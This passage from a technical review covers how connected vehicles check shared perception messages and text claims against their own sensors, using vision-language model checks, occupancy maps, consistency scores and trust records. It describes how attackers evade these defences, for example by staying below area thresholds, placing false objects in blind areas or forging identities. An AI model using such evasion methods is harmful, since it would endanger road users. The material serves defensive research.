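The simplest remedy is to let the model answer "cannot tell". Xie and colleagues found that models rarely mentioned damage to an image unless it was mentioned in the question. When it was, some models began to reply that they could not determine the answer, which lowered measured accuracy by about 20 percentage points on average for LLaVA-NeXT-7B. This may still be an improvement for a checker, because admitting uncertainty is better than guessing correctly by luck.

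GPT-4o lost 9 points on images that were only too bright, so it may have abstained on some it could have read. LLaVA-1.5 hardly changed its answers, although its smaller version correctly identified weather effects 70 per cent of the time when asked directly. That version could recognise a bad image without adjusting its answers to account for it. A receiver would therefore do better to measure image quality separately and skip the comparison when the image is too poor.

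Letting a model answer "Unable to determine" can also go wrong. The questions about future distance in CoVLM-Bench allowed that answer, and Yang and colleagues had excluded questions whose answer was not on record. Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 5.7 per cent, far below the 25 per cent expected from guessing among four options, so it probably chose "Unable to determine" far too often. A checker that did this would raise few false alarms, but it would also rarely confirm or contradict anything.

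Training Qwen3-VL-8B on the task raised its overall score on CoVLM-Bench from 24.7 to 39.6 per cent, because the model became much better at matching objects between views. However, its score for predicting distances fell from 40.7 to 25.7 per cent. Anyone who trains a checker this way would need to test each type of claim separately.

### Remedies tested only on general images

Telling a model to concentrate on the image helps only a little. The instruction raised LLaVA-NeXT-7B's accuracy on photographs with a false text from 29 to 34 per cent, and Qwen2-VL-7B's from 51 to 55 per cent. Deng and colleagues had much more success by training the models on 1,000 examples that included true, false and irrelevant texts, which raised the same scores to 71 and 83 per cent. Accuracy with a true text fell by about 5 points, so the models missed fewer false texts but ignored some good information.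 Without text-only examples in the training, the models tended to reject all text, which in a car would mean constant false alarms.

Input order also matters, since Phi-3.5 followed the text more often when the text came before the image. This result and the finding that a model can identify the right answer and then replace it both support having the model describe the image before it receives the claim. Putting the image first in a single prompt is a weaker remedy than using two separate requests, because the model already has the claim when it answers. With two requests, the model first describes the image without access to the message, then compares its description with the claim.

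SafeCoop compares a sender's message with the receiver's own message in roughly this way, but Gao and colleagues give no separate result for the comparison. The method can count against a true warning if a description leaves out a pedestrian who seemed unimportant. The extra request also adds to a delay that is already too long.

The receiver could ask the model a neutral question, such as what is at a marked place in the image. This is more focused than asking for a general description, and it keeps the claim out of the prompt. It would also help with SafeCoop's position errors. But the place itself can be a clue, as the black-image test showed. As a control, the receiver could also ask about places where the message reports nothing. If the model finds a pedestrian at most of them, its answer about the reported place is weak evidence. None of these experiments tested such control questions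 on driving scenes.

Other methods change how a model chooses its words so that it relies less on language priors. *Towards Reliable Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2026) names two, VCD and OPERA. They may reduce guessing, but a false message is a different problem because it gives the model new text instead of triggering an expectation the model already has.

A separate object detector never receives the message, so neither the wording nor a hidden instruction can change what it reports. It can still miss a pedestrian or report something that isn't there, but engineers can measure how often it makes each error on recorded drives and use those rates in Bayes' rule. To check claims about what a pedestrian is about to do, the receiver would still need a vision-language model or a program that predicts movement.

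## Checking reported objects against measured free space

In the pedestrian example, detecting nobody was evidence against the warning only if the reported place was visible. A detector's list of objects doesn't show which places were visible, but an *occupancy map* does. It shows the road from above and marks each place as occupied, free or unknown.

*On Data Fabrication in Collaborative Vehicular Perception* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2023) uses such maps in a check called Collaborative Anomaly Detection (CAD). CAD protects vehicles that share lidar data, neural features or boxes around objects, but the same comparison could work for a sentence that gives an object's position.

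### How a lidar measures empty space

A lidar sends out laser pulses and records where each one hits a surface. If a pulse hits the road 20 metres ahead, nothing solid stood in its path. CAD builds its map from these points in four steps:

1. Discard points that are off the road or on the ground, and group the rest into clusters, each of which should be one object.
2. Mark the outline of each cluster as occupied.
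3. Divide the surroundings into 360 sectors of one degree. Within each sector, mark as free the stretches where every lidar point is on the ground.
4. Mark everything else as unknown, including the space behind objects and anything more than 50 metres away.

"Free" therefore means pulses reached the ground at that place. A camera-based detector may fail to recognise a pedestrian in a dark coat, but the pedestrian's body still blocks pulses from reaching the road behind it. The evidence weakens with distance because fewer pulses land on each square metre, so CAD stops at 50 metres.

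### The conflict test

Each vehicle broadcasts its map, about 10 kilobytes in size, and an estimate of how each object is moving. The receiver uses these estimates to shift the objects to where they should be at the time of its own latest scan. It then looks for places that one vehicle marks as occupied and another as free. In CAD, the receiver trusts its own map if it covers such a place and otherwise treats the place as unknown.

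The receiver compares the merged map with the objects it has detected from everyone's shared data. A detected object's box that overlaps free space may mark an invented object, and an occupied area without a box may contain a real object that an attacker has hidden. CAD ignores overlaps below a certain area because small errors in timing and position routinely produce them.

For text messages, the useful check is the search for boxes in free space. The search for occupied areas without a box requires a complete list of objects, but a LangCoop message lists only what matters for driving. An object missing from the message is a conflict only if the sender has claimed that the road is clear.

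### What CAD detected

Zhang and colleagues tested CAD in 300 simulated scenarios in which the attacker invented a vehicle and 300 in which it hid one. Each scenario had ten lidar scans and three to five communicating vehicles, including the attacker. In the test most like a text message, the attacker sent a false box, and CAD detected 80.8 per cent of these attacks. Counting ordinary detection errors too, it flagged 84.8 per cent of the false objects and had a false alarm rate of 2.7 per cent. The abstract gives a detection rate of 91.5 per cent, but the results table gives 81 to 84 per cent for the attacks that Zhang and colleagues designed, so the lower figures are safer to use.

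Vehicles that exchange only sentences would not receive maps from each other. Zhang and colleagues still flagged 78.1 per cent of the false objects in the false-box test using only the receiver's own map, but they give no false-alarm rate for that version.

They also recorded lidar data from three cars on a test track in eight staged scenes of five seconds each, then added the attacks to the recordings. CAD flagged 85.3 per cent of the errors with 2.6 per cent false alarms, an average of 1.5 seconds before a collision or braking. The whole check took 92 milliseconds, compared with at least 660 for SafeCoop's image check.

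These results depend on good positioning. When Zhang and colleagues added errors of up to 0.2 metres and 0.2 degrees, detection fell by only 3.1 percentage points. However, the V2X validation study mentioned earlier measured a satellite positioning error of 2.32 metres, more than ten times the 0.2 metres tested here.

Attackers can also stay below the area threshold. Zhang, Zhang and Mao (2026), in *From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving*, put CAD's threshold at about 2.7 square metres. If an attacker shifts the reported box of a real car 1.8 metres wide forward by 1 metre, the box covers only 1.8 square metres of free space. In their tests, small shifts like this got past existing defences at least 87 per cent of the time. Repeated shifts could still make a car brake for a neighbour that seemed to be drifting into its lane. A new check that focuses on the objects most relevant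 to the driving decision caught 58 to 84 per cent of these attacks, with 5 per cent false alarms.

A pedestrian covers less than 1 square metre, so a threshold of 2.7 would never flag an invented one. Lowering it makes small errors in the map look like conflicts. In the 2023 tests, CAD flagged 78.4 per cent of invented pedestrians, but its false-alarm rate rose to 14.5 per cent. (The paper prints the labels of these two figures the other way round, which contradicts its own discussion of them.)

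If these rates applied to single warnings, and 5 per cent of warnings were false, then by Bayes' rule a conflict would raise the probability that a warning is false to 62 per cent for a warning about a vehicle, but only 22 per cent for one about a pedestrian. Both are far below the 99 per cent that the car in the pedestrian example needed before it could safely ignore a warning.

### Measuring how much a sender changes the result

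Hu, Tao and colleagues (2024), in *CP-Guard*, test senders without a map of free space. Their vehicles share neural features, which the receiver decodes into a plan of the scene from above, with each cell labelled as road, vehicle, pedestrian and so on. The receiver makes one plan from its own features and another that also includes the senders' features, then calculates how similar the plans are. For a single class, such as vehicles, the formula is:

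score = sum of (own × combined) / (sum of own + sum of combined)

"Own" and "combined" are the probabilities that the two plans assign to the class in each cell, and the sums run over all cells. With several classes, the formula adds up the numerators and denominators separately and gives rare classes more weight.

Hu and colleagues call the score a "consistency loss", although a higher value means better agreement. They describe 1 as near-perfect agreement, but the formula as printed cannot exceed 0.5. If both plans mark the same ten cells, and no others, as certainly containing a vehicle, the score is 10 / (10 + 10) = 0.5. If the combined plan also marks ten other cells, the score falls to 10 / (10 + 20), or about 0.33.

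The score falls by the same amount whether the sender invented those ten cells or reported a real vehicle that the receiver couldn't see. With an occupancy map, the receiver could tell the two cases apart, because an invented vehicle placed where the receiver can see would overlap free space, while a real hidden vehicle would lie in unknown space. CP-Guard has to rely on honest senders changing the plan less than attackers do.

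The receiver rejects a group of senders if the score is below 0.08. To avoid testing each sender separately, it splits the senders into two groups and tests each group. It accepts a group that passes and splits one that fails, until it has isolated the attackers or found enough honest senders. With one attacker among eight senders, this takes six tests instead of eight. The saving disappears when attackers are common. *CP-Guard+* (2025) also points out that methods of this type have to compute a hypothetical result before they can check it.

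Hu and colleagues tested CP-Guard in simulation. They measured accuracy by dividing the area labelled as a class in both the plan and the ground truth by the area labelled as that class in at least one of them, then averaging over the classes.

| Condition | All classes | Pedestrians |
|---|---|---|
| All senders honest | 40.45% | 21.67% |
| Receiver's own sensors only | 37.09% | 21.21% |
| Attack, no defence | 14.34% | 8.29% |
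| Attack, CP-Guard | 39.34% | 20.48% |

CP-Guard recovered most of the loss, but for pedestrians the receiver would have done slightly better with its own sensors alone. With a threshold of 0.02, CP-Guard failed to reject the attacker and accuracy was 25.97 per cent. With a threshold of 0.15, accuracy was 37.52 per cent, close to the result without any senders, because the receiver had begun to reject honest senders. The best threshold, 0.08, came from tests against the same attack as in the table, so it may not suit other attacks. The paper doesn't report how often CP-Guard rejects an honest sender.

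*CP-uniGuard* (Hu, Tao and colleagues, 2025) extended the method to boxes around objects and let the threshold adapt to recent scores. Average precision was 81.8 per cent with honest senders, 64.1 with only the receiver's own sensors, 44.2 under attack and 80.4 with the defence. But the published formula only measures how well each box that the receiver detected by itself is preserved in the combined result, so extra boxes don't lower the score. The score therefore wouldn't fall if an honest sender revealed a hidden pedestrian, but it also wouldn't fall if an attacker invented one and the other boxes stayed the same. The attacks in the experiments disturbed the features without aiming at a particular object, which probably spoiled existing boxes as well.

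### Comparing internal features

*The Latent Guardian* (2026) criticises defences that compare final outputs for assuming that a malicious message will be a statistical outlier. Such defences can miss a carefully designed attack and sometimes flag ordinary noise. Its own defence, Cerberus, instead looks for conflicts in the structure of the feature maps, the direction of their feature values and the distribution of their strength. With Cerberus, the reported attack success rate was as low as 0.05 per cent, and average precision recovered to 0.88. *GLST* (2026) includes a related test of whether the spatial pattern of a sender's features in important areas resembles the receiver's own.

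However, the receiver's features are not always a safe reference. *All Vehicles Can Lie* (2026) notes that an attacker can disturb them from outside by injecting false signals into the lidar, which could also corrupt an occupancy map.

These feature comparisons can't work on a sentence, because a sentence contains no features. CP-Guard's approach doesn't transfer directly either, since it requires something to combine with the receiver's own features. Testing whether a reported box lies in free space requires only a shape and a location, which some sentences provide.

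### Turning a sentence into a region on the map

No published system appears to check sentences against an occupancy map. The procedure below is an inference that combines SafeCoop's conversion of phrases into positions with CAD's conflict test. The message has to provide three things:

- **An object class**, because the receiver needs to know roughly how much space the object takes up. A truck might be 8 metres long and 2.5 metres wide.
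- **A position with an error range.** SafeCoop produces a distance and an angle, but its confidence value doesn't say how many metres the position could be out.
- **A time**, even for a stationary object, because the sender gives the distance from its own position and may have moved since.

Suppose a car in the left-hand lane reports "a stopped truck about 40 m ahead in my lane" to a receiver level with it in the right-hand lane. The sender will have to brake, which will open a gap in front of it, and the receiver is planning to move into that gap. Both cars are travelling at 10 metres per second and the message is one second old, so the back of the truck should now be about 30 metres ahead. "My lane" means the sender's lane, so the receiver must check the lane to its left.

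Suppose the sender's estimate of the distance has a standard error of 4 metres, and errors in the two cars' positions contribute a standard error of 3 metres. If these errors are independent, the combined standard error is √(4² + 3²) = 5 metres. The receiver marks a *tolerance region* on its map, the stretch of the left-hand lane where the back of the truck could plausibly be. With a tolerance of 10 metres either way, this region runs from 20 to 40 metres ahead.

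If the whole region is free, the map contradicts the claim. If a vehicle occupies part of it, the map supports the claim. If the map shows no vehicle there but part of the region is unknown, the truck could be in that part, so the claim is not observable.

### How wide the region should be

A narrow region causes false alarms because a real truck may be just beyond its far end, leaving the whole region free. A truck nearer than expected doesn't cause this problem because it blocks the sensors' view of the region. A wide region causes misses because it is more likely to contain some other vehicle, which the receiver mistakes for the truck.

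The table assumes that the distance errors follow a normal distribution, the map is correct, and other vehicles are scattered at random along the lane, one every 50 metres on average. The cost column uses the penalties from the pedestrian example. Of 1,000 messages, 50 are false, and the penalty for ignoring a true one is 100 times the penalty for obeying a false one.

| Tolerance | True claims rejected | False claims accepted | Total cost |
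|---|---|---|---|
| ±2.5 m | 31% | 10% | 29,316 |
| ±5 m | 16% | 18% | 15,081 |
| ±10 m | 2.3% | 33% | 2,178 |
| ±15 m | 0.13% | 45% | 151 |
| ±20 m | 0.003% | 55% | 31 |
| Accept every claim | 0 | 100% | 50 |

Only the widest region does better than accepting every claim, and it lets through more than half of the false ones. It is also more likely to include unknown space, and then the receiver often can't reach a conclusion.

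The receiver could be stricter about what counts as the truck. CAD's maps include an estimate of each object's motion, so the receiver needn't count a car moving with the traffic as a stopped truck. Checking the size as well would rule out most parked cars. But if the sender's model has misclassified a stopped van as a truck, the size check might make the receiver reject a warning that was wrong only about the type of vehicle.

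More precise messages reduce both kinds of error. Suppose the sender measures the distance with its lidar and includes the number, and the receiver locates the sender with its own lidar instead of by satellite. If the combined error falls to 0.5 metres, a tolerance of 2 metres rejects as few true claims as 20 metres did before and accepts only about 8 per cent of false ones. The word "about" in the original message therefore makes the receiver's check much less reliable, although a precise number helps only if the sender has measured it.

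### Claims that have no place on the map

Many claims in a driving message, such as those about fog, the colour of a traffic light, intentions or instructions, don't describe a solid object at a place. If a message says "a pedestrian is about to cross from behind the van", the receiver can put the pedestrian and the van on the map, but not the prediction that the pedestrian will cross.

Free space can also be misleading. CAD removes ground points before detecting objects, so it would mark an area with ice, spilled oil or a shallow pothole as free. A receiver that treated that free space as contradicting a report of the hazard would reject a true warning. Similarly, an empty lane doesn't contradict a report that the lane is closed.

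An occupied area on the map doesn't confirm much about the reported object. The map may show that something the size of a van is at the reported place, but not whether it is an ambulance. To check that, the receiver would need a camera and a model that can recognise one.

The claim "The road ahead is clear" can also be checked against measured free space if the sender gives a distance and a time. The receiver marks that stretch of road and checks whether any part of it is occupied. Unlike with a reported object, widening the region causes false alarms, because a longer stretch is more likely to include a vehicle that the sender never meant to rule out. If the receiver shortens the stretch to avoid this, it may miss a real obstacle near the far end.

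## Claims about places the receiver cannot see

A receiver most needs warnings about things it cannot see, such as a pedestrian behind a parked van, but its own sensors can neither support nor contradict these warnings.

A receiver could follow a strict rule, accepting only claims that its perception supports, or a lenient one, rejecting only claims that its perception contradicts. The table applies both rules to 1,000 pedestrian warnings, using the detector from the earlier pedestrian example. As before, 5 per cent of the warnings are false and 70 per cent of the reported places are hidden. For simplicity, finding nobody at a visible place counts as a contradiction.

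| | True warning | False warning |
|---|---|---|
| **Place visible** | 285 warnings: both rules accept 90% | 15 warnings: both rules reject 98% |
| **Place hidden** | 665 warnings: strict rejects all, lenient accepts all | 35 warnings: strict rejects all, lenient accepts all |

The strict rule discards 665 true warnings about hidden places to avoid 35 false ones. If ignoring a true warning is 100 times as bad as braking needlessly, the strict rule causes 66,500 units of harm, compared with 35 for the lenient rule. At the red-light crossing in CoopReflect, the strict rule would discard the truck's warning about the Audi.

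The lenient rule gives no protection against false warnings about hidden places. The figure of 35 holds only if false warnings concern hidden places no more often than true ones do, but an attacker can choose to send warnings only about hidden places. The receiver would then accept every false warning, however many the attacker sent.

Leniency is also wrong for a message that reports a hidden stretch of road as clear. A car that overtakes a truck because of a false report may hit an oncoming vehicle, while a car that ignores a true one only has to wait. With the same penalties, the receiver should accept the report only if its chance of being false is below 1 in 101. If 5 per cent of such reports are false, it should reject them all.

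Engineers who combine data from several sensors have used versions of the lenient rule for years. *Distributed Multi-sensor Multi-view Fusion based on Generalized Covariance Intersection* (2019) describes a case in which the system completely trusts a sensor within the area that only that sensor covers. In other cases the system trusts an unconfirmed object only partially, to a degree set by a confidence factor. Complete trust is reasonable when one operator controls all the sensors, but it would let a dishonest vehicle report made-up objects anywhere that only its sensors cover.

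Both rules depend on knowing what is hidden. *Probabilistic Segmentation for Robust Field of View Estimation* (2025) notes that a system needs an accurate estimate of each sensor's view so that it doesn't classify hidden objects as adversarial. *Sensor Visibility Estimation* (2022) defines visibility as whether the sensor could detect an unknown object at a given location. It separates this from detectability, which also depends on the object's height, material and motion. The difference matters behind a low wall, where a receiver could see a truck but not a small child. If its map marked the place as visible, the receiver would wrongly count its failure to see the child against a true warning.

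### False content in blind areas

Tao, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *GCP*, studied attackers who exploit the lenient rule. In their setup, vehicles share neural features, as in CP-Guard, and the receiver combines these with its own to detect objects. In their "blind area confusion attack", a dishonest sender concentrates false content where the receiver's perception is weak and limits how far the combined result departs from the truth.

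Most earlier defences look for outliers at a single moment. Like CP-Guard, they cannot directly tell an honest report of a hidden object from an invented one. A test tolerant enough to keep honest senders will therefore also accept a moderate amount of false content in blind areas.

Tao and colleagues tested this on V2X-Sim, a dataset of 10,000 frames from the CARLA simulator with five vehicles and a roadside unit. Two participants were malicious, and a quarter of all messages were false. The table gives average precision in per cent, counting a detection as correct if its box overlaps the true one by at least half. The ordinary attack, a standard method called PGD, disturbs the features regardless of what the receiver can see.

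| Defence | Ordinary attack | Blind-area attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.65 | 54.83 |
| MADE | 77.07 | 64.00 |
| CP-Guard | 76.54 | 67.22 |
| ROBOSAC | 73.31 | 68.11 |
| Voting on detected boxes | 71.18 | 70.38 |
| GCP | 77.54 | 76.64 |

With honest senders and no defence, the score was 80.52, and with only the receiver's own sensors it was 64.08. Without a defence, the blind-area attack did less damage than the ordinary attack, so the attacker gives up some effect to stay hidden. But it lowered the score of MADE, which runs several consistency tests on each sender, from nearly the best to slightly below that of a receiver using only its own sensors. ROBOSAC, which searches for a group of senders whose combined result agrees with the receiver's own, also lost much of its advantage.

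The attacker's choice of place hardly affected simple voting on detected boxes. But voting did worst of all the defences under the ordinary attack, probably because it also removes real objects that only one vehicle can see.

### How GCP uses confidence and motion

Tao and colleagues propose GCP, a defence that calculates two scores for each sender, one from the current frame and one from a short history.

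For the first score, GCP pairs the boxes that the receiver detects alone with those it detects after adding the sender's data. Each pair adds a penalty if the boxes overlap poorly or if the sender's data makes the receiver less sure of an object. GCP multiplies the penalty by the receiver's confidence at that place, so a disagreement counts nine times as much where the confidence is 0.9 as where it is 0.1. This weighting protects honest senders who report objects in places the receiver cannot see, but it also makes the first score nearly useless against false content there.

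The confidence values come from a network that detects objects, so they may not measure visibility. The network could give a low value to clear, empty road as well as to the space behind a van. An occupancy map would distinguish the two.

The second score covers the detections that the first neglects: those in which the receiver has little confidence and those that only the sender supplies. GCP looks for each of these objects in the preceding frames, one by one, going back five frames by default. If it finds the object in every frame, it passes the sequence of positions to an *autoencoder*, a neural network trained to compress normal motion and reproduce it. The autoencoder distorts motion unlike its training data, and the size of the distortion becomes part of the score. If GCP cannot find the object in all five frames, it adds a fixed penalty instead.

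In one published scene, honest senders had an average distortion of about 0.01, while the largest values for attackers were above 0.4. A phantom that flickers or jumps is easy to recognise this way. But a real pedestrian who has just walked into the sender's view also has no history, so GCP can penalise an honest sender for a new and urgent warning. GCP also has no history for a sender that has just come within range. Until it has five earlier frames, it relies on the first score alone, which is the weaker one in blind areas.

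Under the blind-area attack, removing either score lowered average precision, from 76.64 per cent with both to 69.23 with only the first and 66.01 with only the second. Under the ordinary attack, the first score alone did almost as well as the full system.

The same idea would be harder to apply to sentences, which give positions less precisely and less often. Suppose a sender rounds distances to the nearest 10 metres and reports once a second on a motorcycle that is pulling away at 4 metres per second. The reported distance would stay the same for two or three messages and then jump by 10 metres. An autoencoder trained on smooth motion might flag this as an attack.

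### The Benjamini–Hochberg test

GCP adds the two scores together, using learned weights, and must then decide which totals are high enough to reject a sender. It first converts each total into a *p-value*, which says how unusual the total would be for an honest sender. For this it needs a calibration set, a collection of totals from normal operation:

p = (1 + number of calibration totals at least as high) / (1 + size of the calibration set)

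Tao and colleagues describe a calibration set of 389 samples. If 38 of them are at least as high as a sender's total, the sender's p-value is 39/390, or 0.1.

Rejecting every sender whose p-value is below a fixed cutoff would produce more mistakes as the number of senders grew. The Benjamini–Hochberg test instead limits the *false discovery rate*, the expected share of flagged senders that are honest. It ranks the p-values from lowest to highest and gives each a limit, which is a chosen level multiplied by the p-value's rank and divided by the number of senders. It then finds the largest p-value within its limit and flags every sender with that p-value or a lower one.

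GCP uses a level of 0.36. The p-values in this example with five senders are invented.

| Rank | p-value | Limit | Within limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.003 | 0.072 | Yes |
| 2 | 0.15 | 0.144 | No |
| 3 | 0.20 | 0.216 | Yes |
| 4 | 0.40 | 0.288 | No |
| 5 | 0.80 | 0.360 | No |

The test flags the first three senders. It flags the second, even though that sender is outside its own limit, because the third is within its limit.

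A level of 0.36 is permissive because it allows more than a third of flagged senders to be honest on average. If every sender is honest, any flag is a mistake, so the test may flag somebody in up to 36 per cent of frames.

The guarantee also depends on how the senders' scores are related. Tao and colleagues first state that it holds under any dependence, but later that it requires a form of positive dependence, which is the correct condition for this version of the test. To support this condition, they report correlations between 0.02 and 0.51 in the 389 samples, but these all come from one simulated scene and are little evidence about other roads. In fog, for example, honest senders' totals might all look unusual compared with those from a clear day.

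### What GCP gains and what it costs

Under the blind-area attack, GCP kept most of the benefit of communication, scoring 12.56 points more than a receiver working alone. With three attackers and half of all messages false, its score fell to about 70 per cent, still 5 to 6 points above the best alternative. When two attackers coordinated their false content, it scored 74.28. The check took 26 milliseconds per frame on one graphics card, fast enough for a moving car.

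The paper's abstract reports that GCP has an advantage of 5 to 8 per cent under other kinds of attack, but the results show a lead of only 0.47 to 0.79 points over the best alternative. GCP's main advantage is therefore in blind areas.

Unlike the SafeCoop experiments, these include a test with no attackers, in which GCP scored 78.42 and the same system without a defence scored 80.52. That loss is about an eighth of what the receiver gained from communication, although Tao and colleagues describe GCP as matching the undefended system. A receiver that rarely met attackers might do better without GCP.

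Tao and colleagues acknowledge that a "slow-drift" attack, in which false content follows a believable path over many frames, could escape the motion test. At the time, they considered such attacks unexplored in real-time systems with several vehicles. In 2026, Zhang and colleagues described small, steady shifts and showed that this kind of false motion can influence a car's decisions.

The same 2026 paper argues that blind-area attacks are less dangerous than they seem, because the hidden areas tend to be far away. In its representative example, the nearest false object was more than 20 metres from the victim. That distance may be typical, but the Audi at the crossing was hidden only about 11 metres from the truck beside the receiver, and a parked van can hide a pedestrian who is even closer.

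### Looking earlier or later

A receiver that can't see a place now may have seen it a few seconds ago. If it detected a pedestrian walking behind a van, it has good reason to accept a warning that someone is there. *Sensor Visibility Estimation* mentions this use of earlier observations to predict an object's path through a hidden area. The prediction assumes that the object keeps moving much as it did before.

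Past observations are better at supporting a claim than at refuting one. Suppose the receiver saw three seconds ago that the space behind the van was empty. A pedestrian walking at 1.5 metres per second could have covered 4.5 metres, enough to enter from the pavement. A car travelling at the Audi's speed could have covered more than 25 metres. The earlier view therefore contradicts the claim only if nothing could have reached the place unseen, and an attacker can avoid a contradiction by inventing an object that enters from another hidden area.

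The receiver can also wait until the place comes into view, but this is often too late. If the receiver needs 8 metres to stop and the van hides the pedestrian until it is 6 metres away, it must decide whether to brake before its sensors can check the warning. The later view can still show whether the sender was right, but an empty space doesn't prove the warning was false, since the pedestrian may have walked away. If the receiver turns onto another road before passing the van, it can't make this later check.

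### Asking other vehicles

Another vehicle may have a clear view of a place the receiver cannot see. *Security-Aware Sensor Fusion with MATE* (Hallyburton and Pajic, 2025) describes a system in which a central computer collects detected objects from vehicles and roadside sensors and estimates how much to trust each sender and each object. The system traces lidar rays to determine what each sender should be able to see. It trusts an object more when a sender reports it, and less when a sender that should see the object doesn't report it. If the place is outside a sender's view, that sender's failure to report the object has no effect.

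In tests at simulated intersections, when one of four observers invented stationary objects, the defence removed 94 per cent of the resulting error. When two of the four invented moving objects, it removed 76 per cent. The error score covers both wrong positions and a wrong number of objects.

This approach assumes that several senders can see the place and that most of the trusted ones are honest. Hallyburton and Pajic state that a single observer cannot establish whether an object is real, and that coordinated attackers can reinforce a false object. The system also relies on senders' reports of what they can see. A dishonest sender could falsify these reports too, and the study left that problem for later work.

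Forged identities are particularly effective for claims about hidden places because few honest vehicles can see those places. If two honest vehicles can see behind the van and both report that the space is empty, an attacker with three identities outvotes them, even if twenty more honest vehicles are nearby. If no honest vehicle can see the place, one extra identity is enough to create apparent agreement. SafeCoop's comparison among senders has the same weakness.

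Treating silence as disagreement would make forged reports harder to pass, but a vehicle that was the only one able to see a real pedestrian would then be outvoted. *Adversarial Trust Poisoning in Vehicular Collaborative Perception* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) showed that an object that looks different from different sides can also make honest vehicles disagree. The defences tested then blamed the targeted honest vehicle in up to 87.76 per cent of scenarios, although nobody had sent a false message. As a partial remedy, Liu, Wang and colleagues had each vehicle mark the regions where its own perception was doubtful and left those regions out of the trust calculation. This reduced the attack's success by 35 to 100 per cent, but the trust calculation can no longer detect lies about those regions.

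### Relying on a sender's record

If no other vehicle can see the place, the receiver may still know how accurate the sender has been. Hallyburton and Pajic keep two totals for each sender, one for evidence in its favour and one for evidence against it. Average trust is the first total divided by the sum of the two.

In a simplified version, a new sender starts with 1 in each total. After 20 confirmed claims, its trust is 21/22, or 95 per cent. One contradiction would lower that only to 21/23, or 91 per cent, so Hallyburton and Pajic give negative evidence extra weight. With a weight of 9, the same contradiction lowers trust to 21/31, or 68 per cent.

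This makes trust slow to gain and quick to lose, but it also penalises honest senders for the receiver's mistakes. Suppose a sender's warnings are all true and concern visible pedestrians, but the receiver's detector misses 10 per cent of those pedestrians. Every ten warnings then add 9 to the total in the sender's favour and 9 to the total against it, so trust in a perfectly accurate sender settles at about 50 per cent.

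A good record is also weak evidence against an attacker who tells the truth until a lie would be useful. Such a sender can correctly report parked cars for an hour and then invent a pedestrian behind a van. Until then, its record is the same as an honest sender's, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and no number of correct reports makes this kind of attacker less likely. A good record is better evidence against hallucination and poor sensors, because those faults usually affect ordinary claims too. Even then, the receiver has to assume that the sender is as accurate about hidden places as about visible ones.

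Reputation also depends on the receiver being able to recognise the sender. Vehicles that pass each other for a few seconds have little time to build a record. Unless some authority links a vehicle's old pseudonym to its new one, changing pseudonyms erases that record, which benefits an attacker with a bad one.

### When no vehicle is assumed honest

GCP checks senders against the receiver's own perception, which it assumes is reliable. *All Vehicles Can Lie* drops this assumption, since an attacker may have disturbed the receiver's lidar. Its method, PRBI, treats the receiver's features as suspect, like those of any sender, and uses the last accepted list of detected objects as its reference.

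The method relies on the fact that a road scene changes little from one frame to the next. It measures similarity by dividing the number of objects that match between two frames by the number of different objects in both frames together. In simulation, this was about 0.8 in normal driving and rarely above 0.3 under attack. If a new frame falls below 0.35, PRBI looks for the attackers:

1. It splits the vehicles, including the receiver, into two groups, with the most suspicious in one group.
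2. It detects objects separately with each group's data and compares each result with the reference.
3. If a group's result is similar enough, every vehicle in the group gets a pass.
4. It estimates the number of attackers from the share of checks that vehicles have passed, and suspects the vehicles with the worst records.

PRBI estimates the number of attackers from the share of checks that pass. In a random split, each attacker has an even chance of being in the other group, so a group is free of all k attackers about one time in 2^k. If a quarter of the checks pass, there are probably two attackers, because 2² = 4. PRBI's splits are not random, but a proof in the paper shows that its way of choosing them moves the estimate towards the true number. PRBI repeats the process until the estimate is stable.

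PRBI therefore treats the receiver's own perception like any other vehicle's. If groups that include the receiver keep failing, PRBI can exclude the receiver's sensor data from the receiver's own picture of the road. The method still assumes that the first frame is correct and that at least one vehicle is honest.

In tests with five vehicles, PRBI needed an average of 2.5 group checks per frame, compared with 7.1 for ROBOSAC. It found every attacker, usually within about four frames. When two of the five vehicles were attackers, it wrongly excluded honest vehicles in 4 to 11 per cent of cases, depending on the settings. With one standard system for combining features, PRBI recovered 79 to 87 per cent of the accuracy lost to three kinds of attack. The estimate took much longer to settle in larger groups, about 100 frames with 15 vehicles and up to 500 with 20, or 10 and 50 seconds at ten frames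 a second.

PRBI is poorly suited to detecting a single false claim about a hidden place. Suppose the last accepted frame contained ten objects, and the new frame contains the same ten and an invented pedestrian behind a van. The similarity is 10/11, or 0.91, far above the threshold. PRBI would start a search only if an attacker added at least 19 false objects at once. The invented pedestrian also becomes part of the next reference, so its presence then counts as normal. One invented pedestrian is enough to stop a car, but the paper accepts such misses on the grounds that an attack that leaves the similarity high has not changed perception significantly.

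## Weighing, questioning or limiting a doubtful message instead of discarding it

A vehicle whose sensors contradict a message can exclude the sender, as SafeCoop does in the tests by Gao and colleagues, or drop only the disputed claim. It can also give the claim less weight, ask for more information, or slow down until its own sensors can see the place. The best choice depends on why the message was false.

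| Response | If an honest sender hallucinated once | If the sender is an attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Exclude the sender | Loses its later true warnings | Stops later lies under that identity |
| Drop the claim | Removes the mistake and little else | Leaves lies that the receiver cannot check |
| Reduce its weight | Softens the mistake | Leaves the lie some influence |
| Ask the sender again | May correct the mistake | Produces the same lie |
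| Slow down and look | Costs a short delay | Gives the attacker a delay to exploit |

One disagreement is not enough to identify an attacker. In the pedestrian example, the detector found nobody after 14.4 per cent of ordinary warnings, often because it had missed a real pedestrian. Suppose that one sender in 1,000 is an attacker whose warnings are all false, and that the detector finds nobody after 98 per cent of those warnings. Each disagreement then multiplies the odds that the sender is an attacker by 0.98 / 0.144, or 6.8. If the disagreements are independent, the probability that the sender is an attacker is 0.7 per cent after one, 24 per cent after three and 94 per cent after five. Two cars that pass each other may never have five disagreements.

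Dropping the claim is less drastic, but *Autonomous Cyber Defense in Connected Vehicles* (2026) points out that blocking a real emergency-braking message to keep out a fake one only replaces one failure with another.

Reducing a warning's weight may not change what the car should do. If the car assumes that half of a sender's warnings are false, and its own sensors then fail once to detect the reported hazard, the warning is 91 per cent likely to be false. That is still below the 99 per cent the car needed before it could ignore the warning. Reducing the weight is more useful if the car has milder options than a full stop.

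### UNCAP: a confidence for each object

Bhatt, Siva and colleagues (2025), in *UNCAP*, present a system in which vehicles state how confident they are about each object they report. It works in four steps:

1. Every vehicle broadcasts its position and heading.
2. The receiver selects senders that are within 50 metres and heading towards the place it wants to reach.
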